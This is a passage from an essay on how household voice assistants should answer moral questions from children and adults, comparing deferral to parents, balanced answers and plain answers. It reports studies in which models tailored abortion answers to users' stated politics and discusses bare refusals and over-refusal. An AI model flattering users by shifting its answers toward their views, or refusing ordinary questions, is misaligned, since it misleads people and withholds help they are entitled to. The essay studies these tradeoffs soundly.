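Driscoll and colleagues also asked parents what they wanted to know about their child's conversations. Twenty of the 24 wanted an alert when something worrying came up, and 13 wanted full transcripts. These parents wanted more than the chance that their child would come and ask, but deferral leaves the child to decide whether to raise the subject. The researchers did not interview any children, who may feel differently about being sent to a parent who has already received an alert.

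Larger surveys are consistent with this evidence but don't settle the question. For *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American parents of teenagers in autumn 2025. About eight in ten were comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot to search for information, but only 18% were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from one. The researchers did not ask about morality, and a question about whether eating meat is wrong could fall into either category. In a spring 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), only 12% of parents with children under 18 had a great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, though this was higher than the 4% among other adults.

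McClain and colleagues also found evidence that weakens the claim that parents know their child. Only 51% of the parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of the teenagers said they did. About four in ten parents had never talked to their teenager about chatbots. Parents of a six-year-old probably have a much better idea of what is on their child's mind than parents of a teenager do.

### A refusal is not a deferral

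Amazon once had Alexa tell children, "I am not able to answer that." A bare refusal like this ends the conversation without directing the child to a parent, so the case for parental authority does not support it. The child may well try an older cousin or a video site next.

A deferral names someone to ask, and a good one also gives the child something to bring to that person, such as a question. "Ask your mum or dad how they decided what to eat" gives a seven-year-old a way to start the conversation, which "Ask a grown-up" does not, and the parent learns what the child is wondering about. Driscoll and colleagues found a similar preference among the parents in their study, most of whom wanted the chatbot to help a child understand a problem rather than simply refuse.

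When an assistant refers a child's moral question to a parent, the parent may ask a chatbot anyway. In *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi Muslim families, one participant described using AI for parenting and asking ChatGPT how to respond to a hurtful message. Others limited the role AI could play for their children, and one wanted it to respond professionally rather than as a friend. Even if the parent does consult a chatbot, they can leave out whatever doesn't suit the child.

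Assistants could also help with the conversation itself. *Adapting AI to the Moment* (2026) describes a study in which 21 parents talked with a child aged six to eight about a difficult subject, such as a conflict with another child, while an AI system called COMPASS assisted the parent. A home assistant built that way would send the child to a parent and then offer the parent help, which is more useful than just telling the child to "ask a grown-up".

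### Would deferral close off the child's future?

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Children can use some rights, such as choosing a religion or a career, only once they are adults. Parents can violate these rights in advance by raising a child in a way that leaves no real choice by adulthood. If assistants refer every contested question back to parents, they may help parents remain the only people the child ever hears from on the subject.

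Some philosophers would restrict the parents too. *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl, 2025) describes Matthew Clayton's view that parents must not steer a child towards any view on which reasonable people disagree, including views for and against eating meat. If Clayton is right, the assistant would be handing the question to someone who ought not to take sides either. Hohl thinks this goes too far, and that parents may try to persuade a child to become a vegan, for example, provided they don't try to control the outcome. On Hohl's account, they must encourage questions, tell the truth, respect other views, and neither punish disagreement nor make the child pretend to agree. They must also make sure the child is exposed to significant influences outside their control.

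That last condition gives defenders of deferral a decent reply. A child with a school, friends and a library has other influences, and an assistant that defers to parents does not take them away. An assistant whose settings a parent controls is a doubtful outside influence anyway. However, Brighouse and Swift warn that many schools share the outlook of the homes around them, so some children hear little else. For those children, an assistant should at least mention that people disagree, which takes one sentence and leaves the parents free to argue their side. The reply is weaker for teenagers, whom Hohl does not count as children for this purpose, because a fifteen-year-old can weigh arguments and should be able to hear some.

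### When there is no safe adult to ask

Suppose a child asks whether it is all right for a father to hit people, and the child's own father is hitting people. "Ask your parents" would then be dangerous advice. It would also lose its justification, because on Brighouse and Swift's account parents hold their authority for the child's benefit.

The usual remedy is to name someone outside the home as well. Some parents in the study by Driscoll and colleagues recognised that a child might not want to approach a parent, and suggested helplines or school counsellors. The assistant cannot identify which homes are unsafe, so it would have to mention a teacher or counsellor whenever a question touches on someone getting hurt, which adds only a few words to the answer.

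Letting the assistant become the child's confidant instead is also risky. In *I am here for you* (2025), 67% of adolescents and 53% of parents preferred a chatbot with a warm, relational style, and the study found that this style appeals especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable teenagers. The children with the fewest people to turn to may be the most likely to settle for a machine, which is a reason to keep pointing them towards a person. But a kitchen speaker is a poor place to do this, because it would read the helpline number aloud, possibly in front of the person the child is afraid of, and the account holder could later find the exchange in the history.

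### The adult who gets a child's answer

Sending a moral question back to the family makes little sense when an adult asks it. A grandmother who asks about abortion has no parent to consult, and she may be the person the family consults. She also loses a useful chance to think the question through with the assistant. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), some users described thinking through moral dilemmas with an AI, and several said it helped them step back from their first emotional reaction. Others questioned whether AI should play any role in shaping moral beliefs, but they could stop asking it moral questions.

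Defenders can reply that the adult loses little, since typing the same question into a phone will get a full answer. That is true of most adults, but probably less true of an elderly or blind person who relies on the smart speaker. A better reply is that the deferral can be worded to suit any age. "Talk it over with someone whose judgment you trust" is reasonable advice for a child or an adult. But it gives an adult little help on its own, and people would soon stop asking. The objection therefore succeeds against a rule of deferring whenever the assistant can't identify the voice.

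### Does it teach the child that the subject is shameful?

A child who gets cheerful answers about squirrels and a stiff "ask a grown-up" about sex or death may conclude that there is something wrong with asking. The problem is worse when siblings are listening. Driscoll and colleagues report a related worry from one parent, who was annoyed, even as an adult, by the phrase "but I have to be clear" in a chatbot's reply and feared that such wording would make a child feel scolded. This is one adult's guess about children, and the reply concerned a question about getting round a school's website block.

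When the assistant sends a question back to the family, it can say that lots of people wonder about it, and use the same friendly voice it uses for questions about squirrels. It should avoid pretending not to know, because a child who later hears it answer an adult will notice. Even with good wording, an observant nine-year-old will work out which subjects are different if the assistant defers only on sex, death and religion. So it should also defer on some ordinary questions that a parent really is the best person to answer, such as why the family has the bedtime it has.

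### What the assistant would say

If a voice the assistant doesn't recognize asks at dinner, "Is it wrong to eat animals?", a good way to defer could be to say, "People disagree about that, and families decide it differently. You could ask someone at the table why they do or don't eat meat." A seven-year-old can do that right away, and a guest would not feel insulted. It is less helpful to a teenager who gave up meat last week and has already had that conversation twice.

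A voice assistant should do more than defer when a child asks, "Can I hit my brother if he hit me first?", because the child may act before a parent gets downstairs. It might answer, "Don't hit him right now. Go and tell a grown-up what happened. If he hurts you a lot, tell a teacher too." Defenders of deferral should accept the opening instruction, because parents who teach their children to hit back can still explain their rule when the child arrives a few minutes later.

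When a parent asks "Is abortion wrong?" with a child colouring nearby, the assistant has nobody to send the question back to. It can still let the parent decide what the child hears. It could say, "People disagree deeply about that. Shall I go into it out loud, or would you rather read about it on your phone?" The parent is the right person to choose because the parent, unlike the assistant, can see the child. If the parent says "out loud", the assistant still needs an actual answer.

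The child may then ask what an abortion is. The assistant would say, "That's a good question for a grown-up you trust," and the parent sitting nearby would have to explain.

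## The case for setting out the sides without taking one

When a parent tells the assistant to go ahead and discuss abortion aloud, a referral to somebody else is not enough. One option is a balanced answer. Its defenders' first argument is about scale. An uncle who says at dinner that eating meat is wrong influences one table, whereas Alexa would give the same verdict in every home that asked, whatever the household's religion or politics.

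*Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2017) gives the example of a teacher who wears a Hillary Clinton button to school during the 2016 American election. Her button is one message among many if her colleagues wear buttons for various candidates, but if every teacher wears a Clinton button, the school itself appears to take a side. A voice assistant that gave moral verdicts would be like the second case, because millions of homes would hear the same view. It might also change users' minds, since *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the positions language models express influence their users' political attitudes.

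The other argument is about respect and trust. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose rules without knowing their own place in society. A vegan parent might like a speaker that condemns eating meat, but if they didn't know which verdict the company would pick, they would not choose a rule that allows verdicts. Stray and colleagues also argue that one source everybody trusts is better than several rival sources. This argument is fairly strong for a shared device, because a teenager and a grandfather who disagree about abortion have to share the same speaker.

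### The neutral chairman

Schoolteachers debated whether to take sides on moral questions long before voice assistants existed. In 1967 Lawrence Stenhouse began the Humanities Curriculum Project, which asked how a teacher in a democracy should handle controversial questions of value. Its premises, listed in *Safari Profiles* (MacDonald, 1975), were that adolescents should discuss such questions in class, that the teacher should not promote a view, and that the discussion should protect disagreement rather than aim for consensus. The teacher became a "neutral chairman" who had to listen, summarise, control interruptions, bring in new evidence, put up with silence and stop the group from agreeing too soon.

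Despite the project's neutrality, critics on the left called it bourgeois indoctrination, critics on the right called it dangerous revolution, and some academics accused it of ethical relativism. MacDonald, who ran the evaluation, reports reactions ranging from "dismal failure to spectacular success". Tests suggested that pupils' language skills and self-esteem improved when their teachers had training, but he admits the tests were seriously flawed.

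Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy returned to the question in *The Political Classroom*, based on a study of 1,001 students that Michigan Public (2015) dates to 2005–2009. They reject any fixed rule and argue that teachers should decide case by case whether to share a view as one among many, but should be much warier of advocating it. Of 518 students surveyed, 79% thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions, but about half of 35 teachers worried that doing so would sway students. McAvoy thinks a teacher's opinion carries less weight when students have done a lot of discussing themselves.

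A smart speaker resembles a lecture more than a discussion, so this finding favours withholding the verdict. The analogy is poor in other ways, because Stenhouse's pupils, not their chairman, supplied the sides. They worked in groups of up to about 15, with packs of printed and filmed evidence to interpret. An assistant that recites two positions takes the place of the pack but leaves the discussion without a chairman. It cannot tell that a seven-year-old stopped following halfway through, or that her sister is waiting to speak. A parent could act as chairman, if one is present and willing.

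Stenhouse's project was also for adolescents, and McAvoy limits her argument to high schools, noting that teachers of younger children may have different concerns. The classroom debate therefore offers little support for giving a balanced answer to a six-year-old.

### Three policies that people call neutral

An assistant can decline to answer, as Apple's leaked guidelines let Siri do. It can also report who believes what, for example that Jains avoid meat and most Americans eat it, or give each side's best reasons. These approaches affect a listener differently, though people call all of them neutral.

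Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that AI cannot be fully neutral but can get closer in several ways, each with drawbacks. They tested nine models on 7,314 political queries. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that refusals scored 100% on safety but badly on usefulness, while presenting all the reasonable views was fair but risked overloading the user. Fisher and colleagues add that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. For example, a voice assistant that won't discuss the ethics of eating meat favours the habits of a household that already eats it.

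Reporting who believes what is easy to check and easy for a child to follow. However, a plain fact can sound like a recommendation. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that avoids a question about school funding by stating the current share of the budget, which a listener may take as approval of that share. "Most people eat meat" has the same problem. Such reports also don't give the child the reasons behind each view.

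Giving each side's reasons takes the most time and skill, because the assistant has to state each case in a way its supporters would recognise. It is also the only one of these policies that helps people think, which makes it the most worth defending. But it still affects the family. Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. A five-year-old who learns from the assistant that some people think eating animals is wrong may refuse dinner, even though the assistant took no side. Defenders can claim only that the assistant wasn't trying to influence anyone.

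### Do people find the answers balanced?

In the largest study of perceived slant, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models 30 political questions and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, for a total of 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Republicans and Democrats both thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025).

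The researchers then told the models to be neutral. People found the new answers less slanted and better, and were more likely to trust them. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round in which Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that people had judged unslanted. Hall also reports that people rated a death penalty answer from Amazon's Nova, one of the model families behind Alexa+, as leaning fairly far right. Slant can go either way, though one typed answer is poor evidence about what an Echo would say.

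Stray and colleagues asked whether people on opposite sides of a dispute can approve of the same answer, which is a more useful question for a shared home. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts on 20 American disputes about values and collected 1,600 replies. Some were AI models' ordinary replies. GPT-5.4 wrote the others, following instructions either to argue one side or to give each side a short paragraph and end by acknowledging the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

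One definition of the most neutral reply has two steps. The first is to discard any reply if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The second is to pick, from the replies that remain, the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, a reply that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

| Reply | Average approval, more conservative side | Average approval, more liberal side |
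|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT giving both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude's ordinary reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok's ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced reply was the most neutral on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of reply was the most neutral on more than 15%. On average, approval was less than 10% lower for it than for a reply that took the person's own side. The drop was much larger on abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the reply gave both sides. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all.

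The best evidence for balanced answers concerns adults reading about public policy on a screen. Whether abortion should be legal is a different question from whether it is wrong, and none of these adults had to listen to the answer next to a relative who disagreed.

Short answers make balance harder. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for the Washington Post, Schaul (2026) limited models to 30 words, or roughly 12 seconds of speech. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a repeat of the test in which removing only the word limit cut that share to 62%, and cut the share for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 from 38% to 16.7%. Language models did most of the scoring in the repeat, but the drops are large. Short answers can still be balanced, since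 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time under the limit, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

How balanced an assistant is can also depend on who has been talking to it. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In the conversations about abortion, most of the scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Five systems declined to give their own view in 76% to 100% of answers (Timoneda counts describing both sides as declining), but GPT declined in only 7%. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that loaded wording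 and stated ideology also shifted the answers of ten models.

If a voice assistant in a kitchen adjusted its answers to opinions it had heard earlier in the conversation, whoever spoke last could sway an answer that everyone hears. A teenager who has just complained to the assistant about factory farms might get a different account of the ethics of meat than the grandfather would. A maker that wants balance in a shared home should probably have the assistant disregard earlier opinions when it answers a contested moral question.

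### False balance, and who picks the sides

In February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeted memes had done society more harm, and it left each person to decide. Hall writes that Google quickly fixed this. But more than two years later, Gemini was the only model in Schaul's test to offer an argument for conquering territory to get resources. Critics call this false balance because it treats an indefensible view as a serious alternative. An adult can usually recognise a token argument, but a child may think the question is really open.

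Defenders can reply that balance is only for contested questions. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction, and McAvoy says schools may teach against racism because racism undermines political equality. Models can apply this distinction in clear cases. In Timoneda's experiment, all six systems condemned Nazism, even when the user had expressed sympathy for it. Five of those systems mostly took no side on abortion.

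That answers the objection for extreme cases but not for hitting a brother, where somebody still has to decide how much of the question is settled. The LessWrong post counts a political question as live if at least 30% of each party supports the answer associated with that party. This test is easy to apply, but a similar count of supporters would have made slavery a contested question in the United States in 1850. The philosopher Michael Hand looks at the strength of the reasons instead.

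Choosing which sides to present also requires a value judgement. On eating animals, an assistant with twelve seconds to answer will probably describe a vegan and a contented meat-eater, and leave out the family that keeps halal, the hunter who won't buy supermarket chicken and the person who objects only to factory farms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that the alignment target depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. Defenders of setting out the sides should admit this, but they can still argue, as Fisher and colleagues do following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees. They can also test an assistant's neutrality by asking people who hold each view whether the assistant described that view fairly. Devout families would be good people to ask, since there is already evidence that models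 sideline religious perspectives.

Another old objection is that this approach teaches relativism, since a child who hears "some people think" after every moral question may conclude that nobody can be right. When Timoneda's scripted users pressed Gemma, an open model from Google, it replied that the abortion question had no objective answer. That is itself a philosophical position, and many religious parents would reject it. To stay neutral, an assistant should say that people disagree and stop there.

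A balanced answer is harder to defend when the person asking is a young child who needs to know what to do, such as a six-year-old whose brother has just hit him. The assistant could tell the child what to do before describing the disagreement, but that would be a directive answer, so balance alone would not be enough.

### What the assistant would say

If someone at dinner asks, "Is it wrong to eat animals?", the assistant might answer, "People disagree. Some say it's wrong, because animals feel pain and most of us can eat well without them. Others say it's fine if the animals have good lives, because people need food and matter more than animals do." This gives the guest, the host and the teenager each something to argue with. A seven-year-old can follow it, though the mention of pain may put her off her meal. The answer is also a little unfair to meat-eaters, many of whom approve of eating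 meat regardless of how the animals lived.

Someone will then ask what the assistant thinks. In one of McAvoy's examples, a teacher responds well when students ask for his view on banning assault rifles. He says it is for them to decide and invites someone from each side to give the best argument for the view they disagree with. The assistant could ask the people at the table to do the same, which would make it more like Stenhouse's chairman. Families would probably enjoy this once or twice and then find it annoying.

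A balanced answer to "Can I hit my brother if he hit me first?" would be "Most people say you shouldn't hit him to get even. Some say you can hit back if it's the only way to stop someone hurting you." This describes both views fairly, but the answer needs the same opening instruction as the deferral did, because a furious child will remember the words "you can hit back".

If a parent asks "Is abortion wrong?" while a child is colouring nearby, and wants the answer aloud, the assistant could say: "People disagree deeply. Many who say it's wrong believe a human life deserves protection even before birth. Many who say it isn't wrong believe a woman should decide what happens to her own body, and that early in pregnancy there isn't yet a person to harm. Others think it depends on the circumstances." This answer avoids "baby" and "fetus", which many listeners would hear as taking a side, and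 leaves out clinical detail because of the child. The side presented first may still have an advantage. A parent who believes abortion is killing may also resent hearing the speaker present the opposite view as respectable in front of the child. Better wording would not help, because this parent objects to the balance itself.

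## The case for a plain answer where the reasons are strong

The parent who objects to balance on abortion thinks the assistant has treated a closed question as an open one. Almost every parent would make the same complaint if a child asked whether it was all right to torture a cat and the assistant gave arguments for and against. Pointing out that people disagree would not do much to justify that answer. Anyone who wants plain answers to some questions and balanced answers to others therefore needs a rule for telling them apart. Teachers need one too, and philosophers of education have argued for more than forty years about what it should be.

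### Weighing reasons instead of counting people

In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed that schools should teach a matter as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Philosophers call this the epistemic criterion. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) compares it with Charles Bailey's earlier behavioural criterion, under which a matter is controversial whenever a number of people disagree about it. Bailey's rule is much easier to apply, but it would let a class debate whether the Holocaust happened, because some people deny it. Bertucio cites a 2014 case in which Californian eighth-graders had to hold that debate.

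Michael Hand defended Dearden's criterion in a 2008 paper, *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) sets out the argument. Education should above all make people able and inclined to think rationally, so teachers should show pupils the evidence for a claim and encourage them to accept it only if the evidence is good enough. If teachers stay neutral on everything people dispute, pupils will conclude that agreement, rather than evidence, justifies a belief.

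Hand also rejects a political criterion, under which teachers take a side only where the public values of a liberal democracy settle the matter. He thinks this confuses advice with force. *Reading Task*, a guide for students (Aldridge, 2026), gives his example of healthy eating, which the state should not force on anyone but schools are right to encourage. The point applies easily to a voice assistant, which can't force anyone to do anything.

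In *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, Hand (2019) calls a disagreement reasonable only if the available evidence and arguments are compatible with more than one conclusion. Two of his critics, Matthew Clayton and David Stevens, call a disagreement reasonable whenever reasonable people disagree, even if some of them are reasoning badly in that case. Contested moral questions are contested in Clayton and Stevens's sense, so the arguments might still settle them, and Hand thinks a teacher should then say so.

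### Does neutrality mislead a child?

In *When to teach for belief* (2017), Tillson supports a version of the criterion but thinks Hand defended it badly. Hand worried that pupils whose teacher stays neutral on a well-supported claim will stop taking evidence seriously. Tillson agrees with Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, who replied that when a maths teacher withholds an answer, pupils assume they are supposed to work it out. Hand also argued that a teacher can reliably persuade pupils of an unproven belief only by manipulating them. Tillson answers that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable, and that a teacher can pass on such evidence honestly.

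The maths example works better in a classroom than in a home, because a maths teacher checks the work and comes back the next day. If a voice assistant gives two views on tormenting the cat and then stops, perhaps nobody will ever correct the impression it leaves.

Tillson bases the criterion on what is at stake instead. He imagines a doctor telling a smoker with lung cancer that smoking probably caused it, and that the doctor never mentioned the risk because the patient never asked. Where a false belief would do serious harm, people who know the truth have a moral duty to pass it on. A six-year-old deciding whether to hit someone is in a similar position to the smoker, with less at stake. But Tillson says he is much less clear about how much the criterion should matter outside teaching, so it may not apply to a kitchen speaker, which is not a teacher.

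### Why some moral standards count as justified

The case for a plain answer depends on at least some moral claims being well enough supported to teach as true. Hand argues in *A Theory of Moral Education* that reasonable disagreement about morality "does not go all the way down". The standards he considers justified forbid killing, causing harm, stealing, extortion, lying and cheating. They also require people to treat others fairly, keep promises and help those in need.

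Hand's argument for shared standards starts from three permanent facts about human life. People are roughly equal in strength, so nobody can safely ignore everyone else's anger. They care about others, but unreliably and unevenly. And there is not quite enough of what they want. In these conditions, cooperation tends to break down and fights tend to break out, which Hand calls the problem of sociality. Neither self-interest nor kindness is dependable enough to keep the peace. People therefore need some shared standards, and each person has to want everyone to keep them and has to support penalties for those who don't.

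Clayton and Stevens object, in *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, that this argument leaves out people who can do nothing for us or to us, such as distant future generations. Hand accepts that standards which benefit only those generations would need a different argument. The rule against torturing the cat seems to need one too. A cat cannot join a human agreement or take revenge for a broken one, so the problem of sociality does not obviously explain why torturing it is wrong, though few moral questions are more settled. Hand leaves room for other arguments, and an assistant could simply answer that torture hurts the cat.

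Hand, in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, sorts moral standards into three groups.

| Group | State of the reasons | Teacher's aim | Hand's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified | Decisive reason to accept the standard | Pupils understand and accept the justification | Keep your promises; do not cheat |
| Controversial | Arguments inconclusive | Pupils know both cases and form their own view | Do not eat meat; vote in elections |
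| Unjustified | Decisive reason to reject the standard | Pupils see what is wrong with the arguments for it | Do not masturbate; do not engage in homosexual acts |

The moral standards Hand calls unjustified would cause the most trouble in a home. Hand (2007), in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?*, concludes that the moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible. Aldridge explains that teachers should therefore encourage pupils to believe that homosexual acts are morally acceptable. A voice assistant that followed Hand would tell a child in a devout household that there is no good reason for something the grandparents believe, possibly while they were listening. If it gave both sides instead, it might tell a gay fifteen-year-old at the same table that their future relationships are up for debate.

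Hand's test gives a clear answer here, but a maker could accept his reasoning and still doubt that a company should give that answer in people's homes. A more cautious assistant could say plainly that it is wrong to bully or hurt someone for being gay, which hardly anyone disputes, and leave the rest to the family, though Hand would probably call that evasive.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

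Dearden recognized the main difficulty, which is that serious people can disagree about whether a question is open, because one side thinks it already knows the answer. He asked whether a vote or a panel of experts could settle such cases, or whether the outcome would depend on who had the power to enforce a view. The only reassurance he offered was that people often agree that a question is controversial even when they agree on nothing else about it.

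David Archard objected that conscientious people can disagree endlessly about which reasons are good ones. Hand replied that conscientious people are not usually confused, and have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio finds this hard to believe of abortion, euthanasia or torture, where much of the argument is about whose reasons count. He predicts that in practice "the majority of educators (or of the loudest)" will decide, in which case the epistemic criterion would again depend on how many people hold a view.

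Bertucio's worry has some historical support. Dearden defined reason as the public knowledge and critical standards that people have developed so far. A teacher who applied that definition in a slave-owning society might have sincerely concluded that the morality of slavery was an open question, or even that it was settled in slavery's favour.

Anders and Shudak would count a dispute as controversial if the authorities in the relevant fields cannot agree. Tillson also tells teachers to rely on expert consensus, since nobody can check everything personally. Relying on experts works well for questions about vaccines. In ethics it is less clear who the experts are, and a Catholic family and a secular one would name different people.

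Agreement between rival moral theories may be a better guide. In *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, Sowey and Lockrobin reject most of Hand's programme, but they agree that people with quite different moral theories will all condemn some acts, such as wantonly harming innocent people, and that it is deceptive to present the wrongness of such acts as an open question. They list nine reasons why lying might be wrong and point out that people can share a standard without sharing the reason for it. An assistant can therefore give a child one good reason without suggesting that it is the only one.

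But they doubt that teachers can do the sorting. A teacher usually works alone, with no colleague to notice a bias, and clever people are if anything worse at seeing their own biases. Hand (2020), in *Directing moral inquiry*, denies that the task is unreasonably demanding. The makers of voice assistants are better placed than teachers, since they can pay people with many different outlooks to check the sorting before anyone hears an answer.

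A child might well ask a voice assistant whether parents are allowed to smack. Hand classifies the ban on smacking as controversial. His critic Doret de Ruyter replied that research had already shown smacking to be ineffective at teaching children moral rules. *In defence of rational moral education* (Hand, 2019) cites the same 2002 review as de Ruyter to argue that professionals were divided. Hand adds that his theory would survive even if he had misclassified this standard. That is a fair defence of the theory, but an assistant that relied on the same misclassification would give a child the wrong answer. Hand's evidence on smacking is also now more than twenty years old, so a maker would have to keep its classifications up to date.

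Which of the two mistakes is worse depends on the case. A company whose assistant treats an open moral question as settled is preaching to millions of people, but a child who hears a settled question treated as open may think cruelty is a matter of taste. A sensible maker would give directive answers only where moral outlooks that agree on little else support the same verdict, and balanced answers when in doubt. The exception is when somebody is about to get hurt. The assistant should then answer directly even if in doubt, because an injury can't be undone and the child can hear the other side of the argument later.

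### Sorting the three test questions

To apply the test, the assistant has to work out which moral standard the question is about, find the best case on each side, and decide whether both cases remain defensible given the arguments. Many questions pass the test only in part.

The question *"Can I hit my brother if he hit me first?"* falls under the ban on causing harm, which Hand considers justified. The best argument for an exception is that the brother started it. This is a weak argument for revenge, because retaliation is exactly the kind of conflict the standards exist to prevent, but a much better one for self-defence. Sowey and Lockrobin stress that people who accept a standard can still reasonably disagree about how to apply it, and families do disagree about hitting back to make someone stop. The assistant should therefore give a directive answer about revenge but not about self-defence.

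The assistant might say, "No, not to get even. It would hurt him, and he'd probably hit you again. Move away and tell a grown-up what happened. When you've both calmed down, what could you say to him?" If the child asks what to do when he won't stop, it could add, "Get away and shout for help. Families have different rules about pushing someone off you, so ask what your family's rule is."

The question "Is it wrong to eat animals?" is harder to sort than Hand's table suggests. Tillson thinks the harm to animals is a decisive reason not to kill them for food, and that the taste of meat does not come close to outweighing it. Hand replies that Tillson needs to prove that animals have a right not to be harmed, and has only assumed it. Sowey and Lockrobin find it odd that Hand treats "do not kill" as settled and "do not eat meat" as open, when somebody has to kill the animal. The oddity disappears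 if "do not kill" covers only people, but whether it should is the point in dispute. Hand and Tillson both accept the epistemic criterion but sort the question differently, which is a good reason for a speaker not to give a verdict.

Part of the question has a plain answer. The assistant could say, "Hurting animals for fun is wrong, because they feel it. Whether it's wrong to eat them is harder. It depends on how much an animal's life matters compared with what people get from eating it, and people who've thought hard about that still disagree. What do you think matters most?" The guest who was teasing the host will probably find this a bit earnest, but it gives the seven-year-old one clear moral claim, which a purely balanced answer would not.

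The question "Is abortion wrong?" does not warrant a directive answer. In 2016, when the American constitution still protected abortion, Anders and Shudak listed it among the questions on which people reason their way to opposite conclusions. If a parent asks while a child is colouring nearby, the assistant might say, "I don't think the arguments settle that. They depend on when a developing human life has the same claim to protection as you or I do, and on how far anyone should have to continue a pregnancy. Shall I give you the best case on each side?"

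Saying that the arguments don't settle the question won't satisfy a parent who thinks they do. But unlike "people disagree", it commits the assistant to a claim about the arguments that the parent can dispute.

### Giving the reason and inviting the child to think

Hand distinguishes directive teaching, which aims to persuade, from didactic teaching, which works by telling. A maths teacher who steers a class towards a proof without ever stating it is directive but not didactic. Critics of directive teaching often picture a sermon, which is both. A smart speaker has only a few seconds, so it will usually have to do some telling, but it can still give its reason and ask a question.

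Warnick and Smith suggest "soft-directive teaching", in which the teacher states a position, gives the reasons for it, and adds that "you should also think carefully about why we might be wrong". This is a good model for a voice assistant that talks to children, but the assistant shouldn't add that caveat to every answer. Tillson points out that a teacher who uses the same modest tone for everything gives pupils equal confidence that dinosaurs existed and that an asteroid killed them. Similarly, an assistant should sound surer that torturing the cat is wrong than that a white lie about a present is fine, and it shouldn't tell a six-year-old that it might be wrong about the cat.

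The invitation also has to be honest. Sowey and Lockrobin have watched teachers run discussions in which pupils could say anything as long as they ended up at the teacher's conclusion, and they think pupils lose trust once they notice. An assistant that asks "What do you think?" and then corrects every answer but one would be doing the same thing. It would do better to give the verdict first and then ask about a question that is still open, such as what to say to the brother.

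An assistant can also take a side unintentionally, through small signals. Tillson calls it "micro-directivity" when a teacher nods at one pupil's remark and raises an eyebrow at another's. An assistant does the same when it replies "Great point!" to the child who defends eating meat and "Okay" to the sister who doesn't.

Sowey and Lockrobin note that pupils may accept a sound argument for the wrong reason, only because a teacher gave it. A child might do the same with an answer from a smart speaker.

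### Can current models do the sorting?

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues had Americans rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o against advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is evidence that the model writes advice people approve of, which is useful in a shared home. But the raters' approval, which by Hand's standard is only a count of people who agree, can't establish that the advice was right.

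Consistency is a bigger problem. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse the advice. People did not show this bias. Both biases appeared again in a third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers think the biases probably come from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

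A child who has seen a friend steal might ask "Should I tell the teacher?" while the child's sister asks "Should I keep quiet about it?" A model biased toward answering no could say no to both. A balanced answer would do less harm, because it would give no verdict that could change with the wording of the question.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be steadier. Neither experiment tested whether a model can tell a settled question from a contested one. In Timoneda's scripted conversations, most systems treated Nazism as settled and abortion as open, but those cases are easy to classify. Most of a six-year-old's questions about right and wrong are probably the common-sense kind that Google admits models handle badly.

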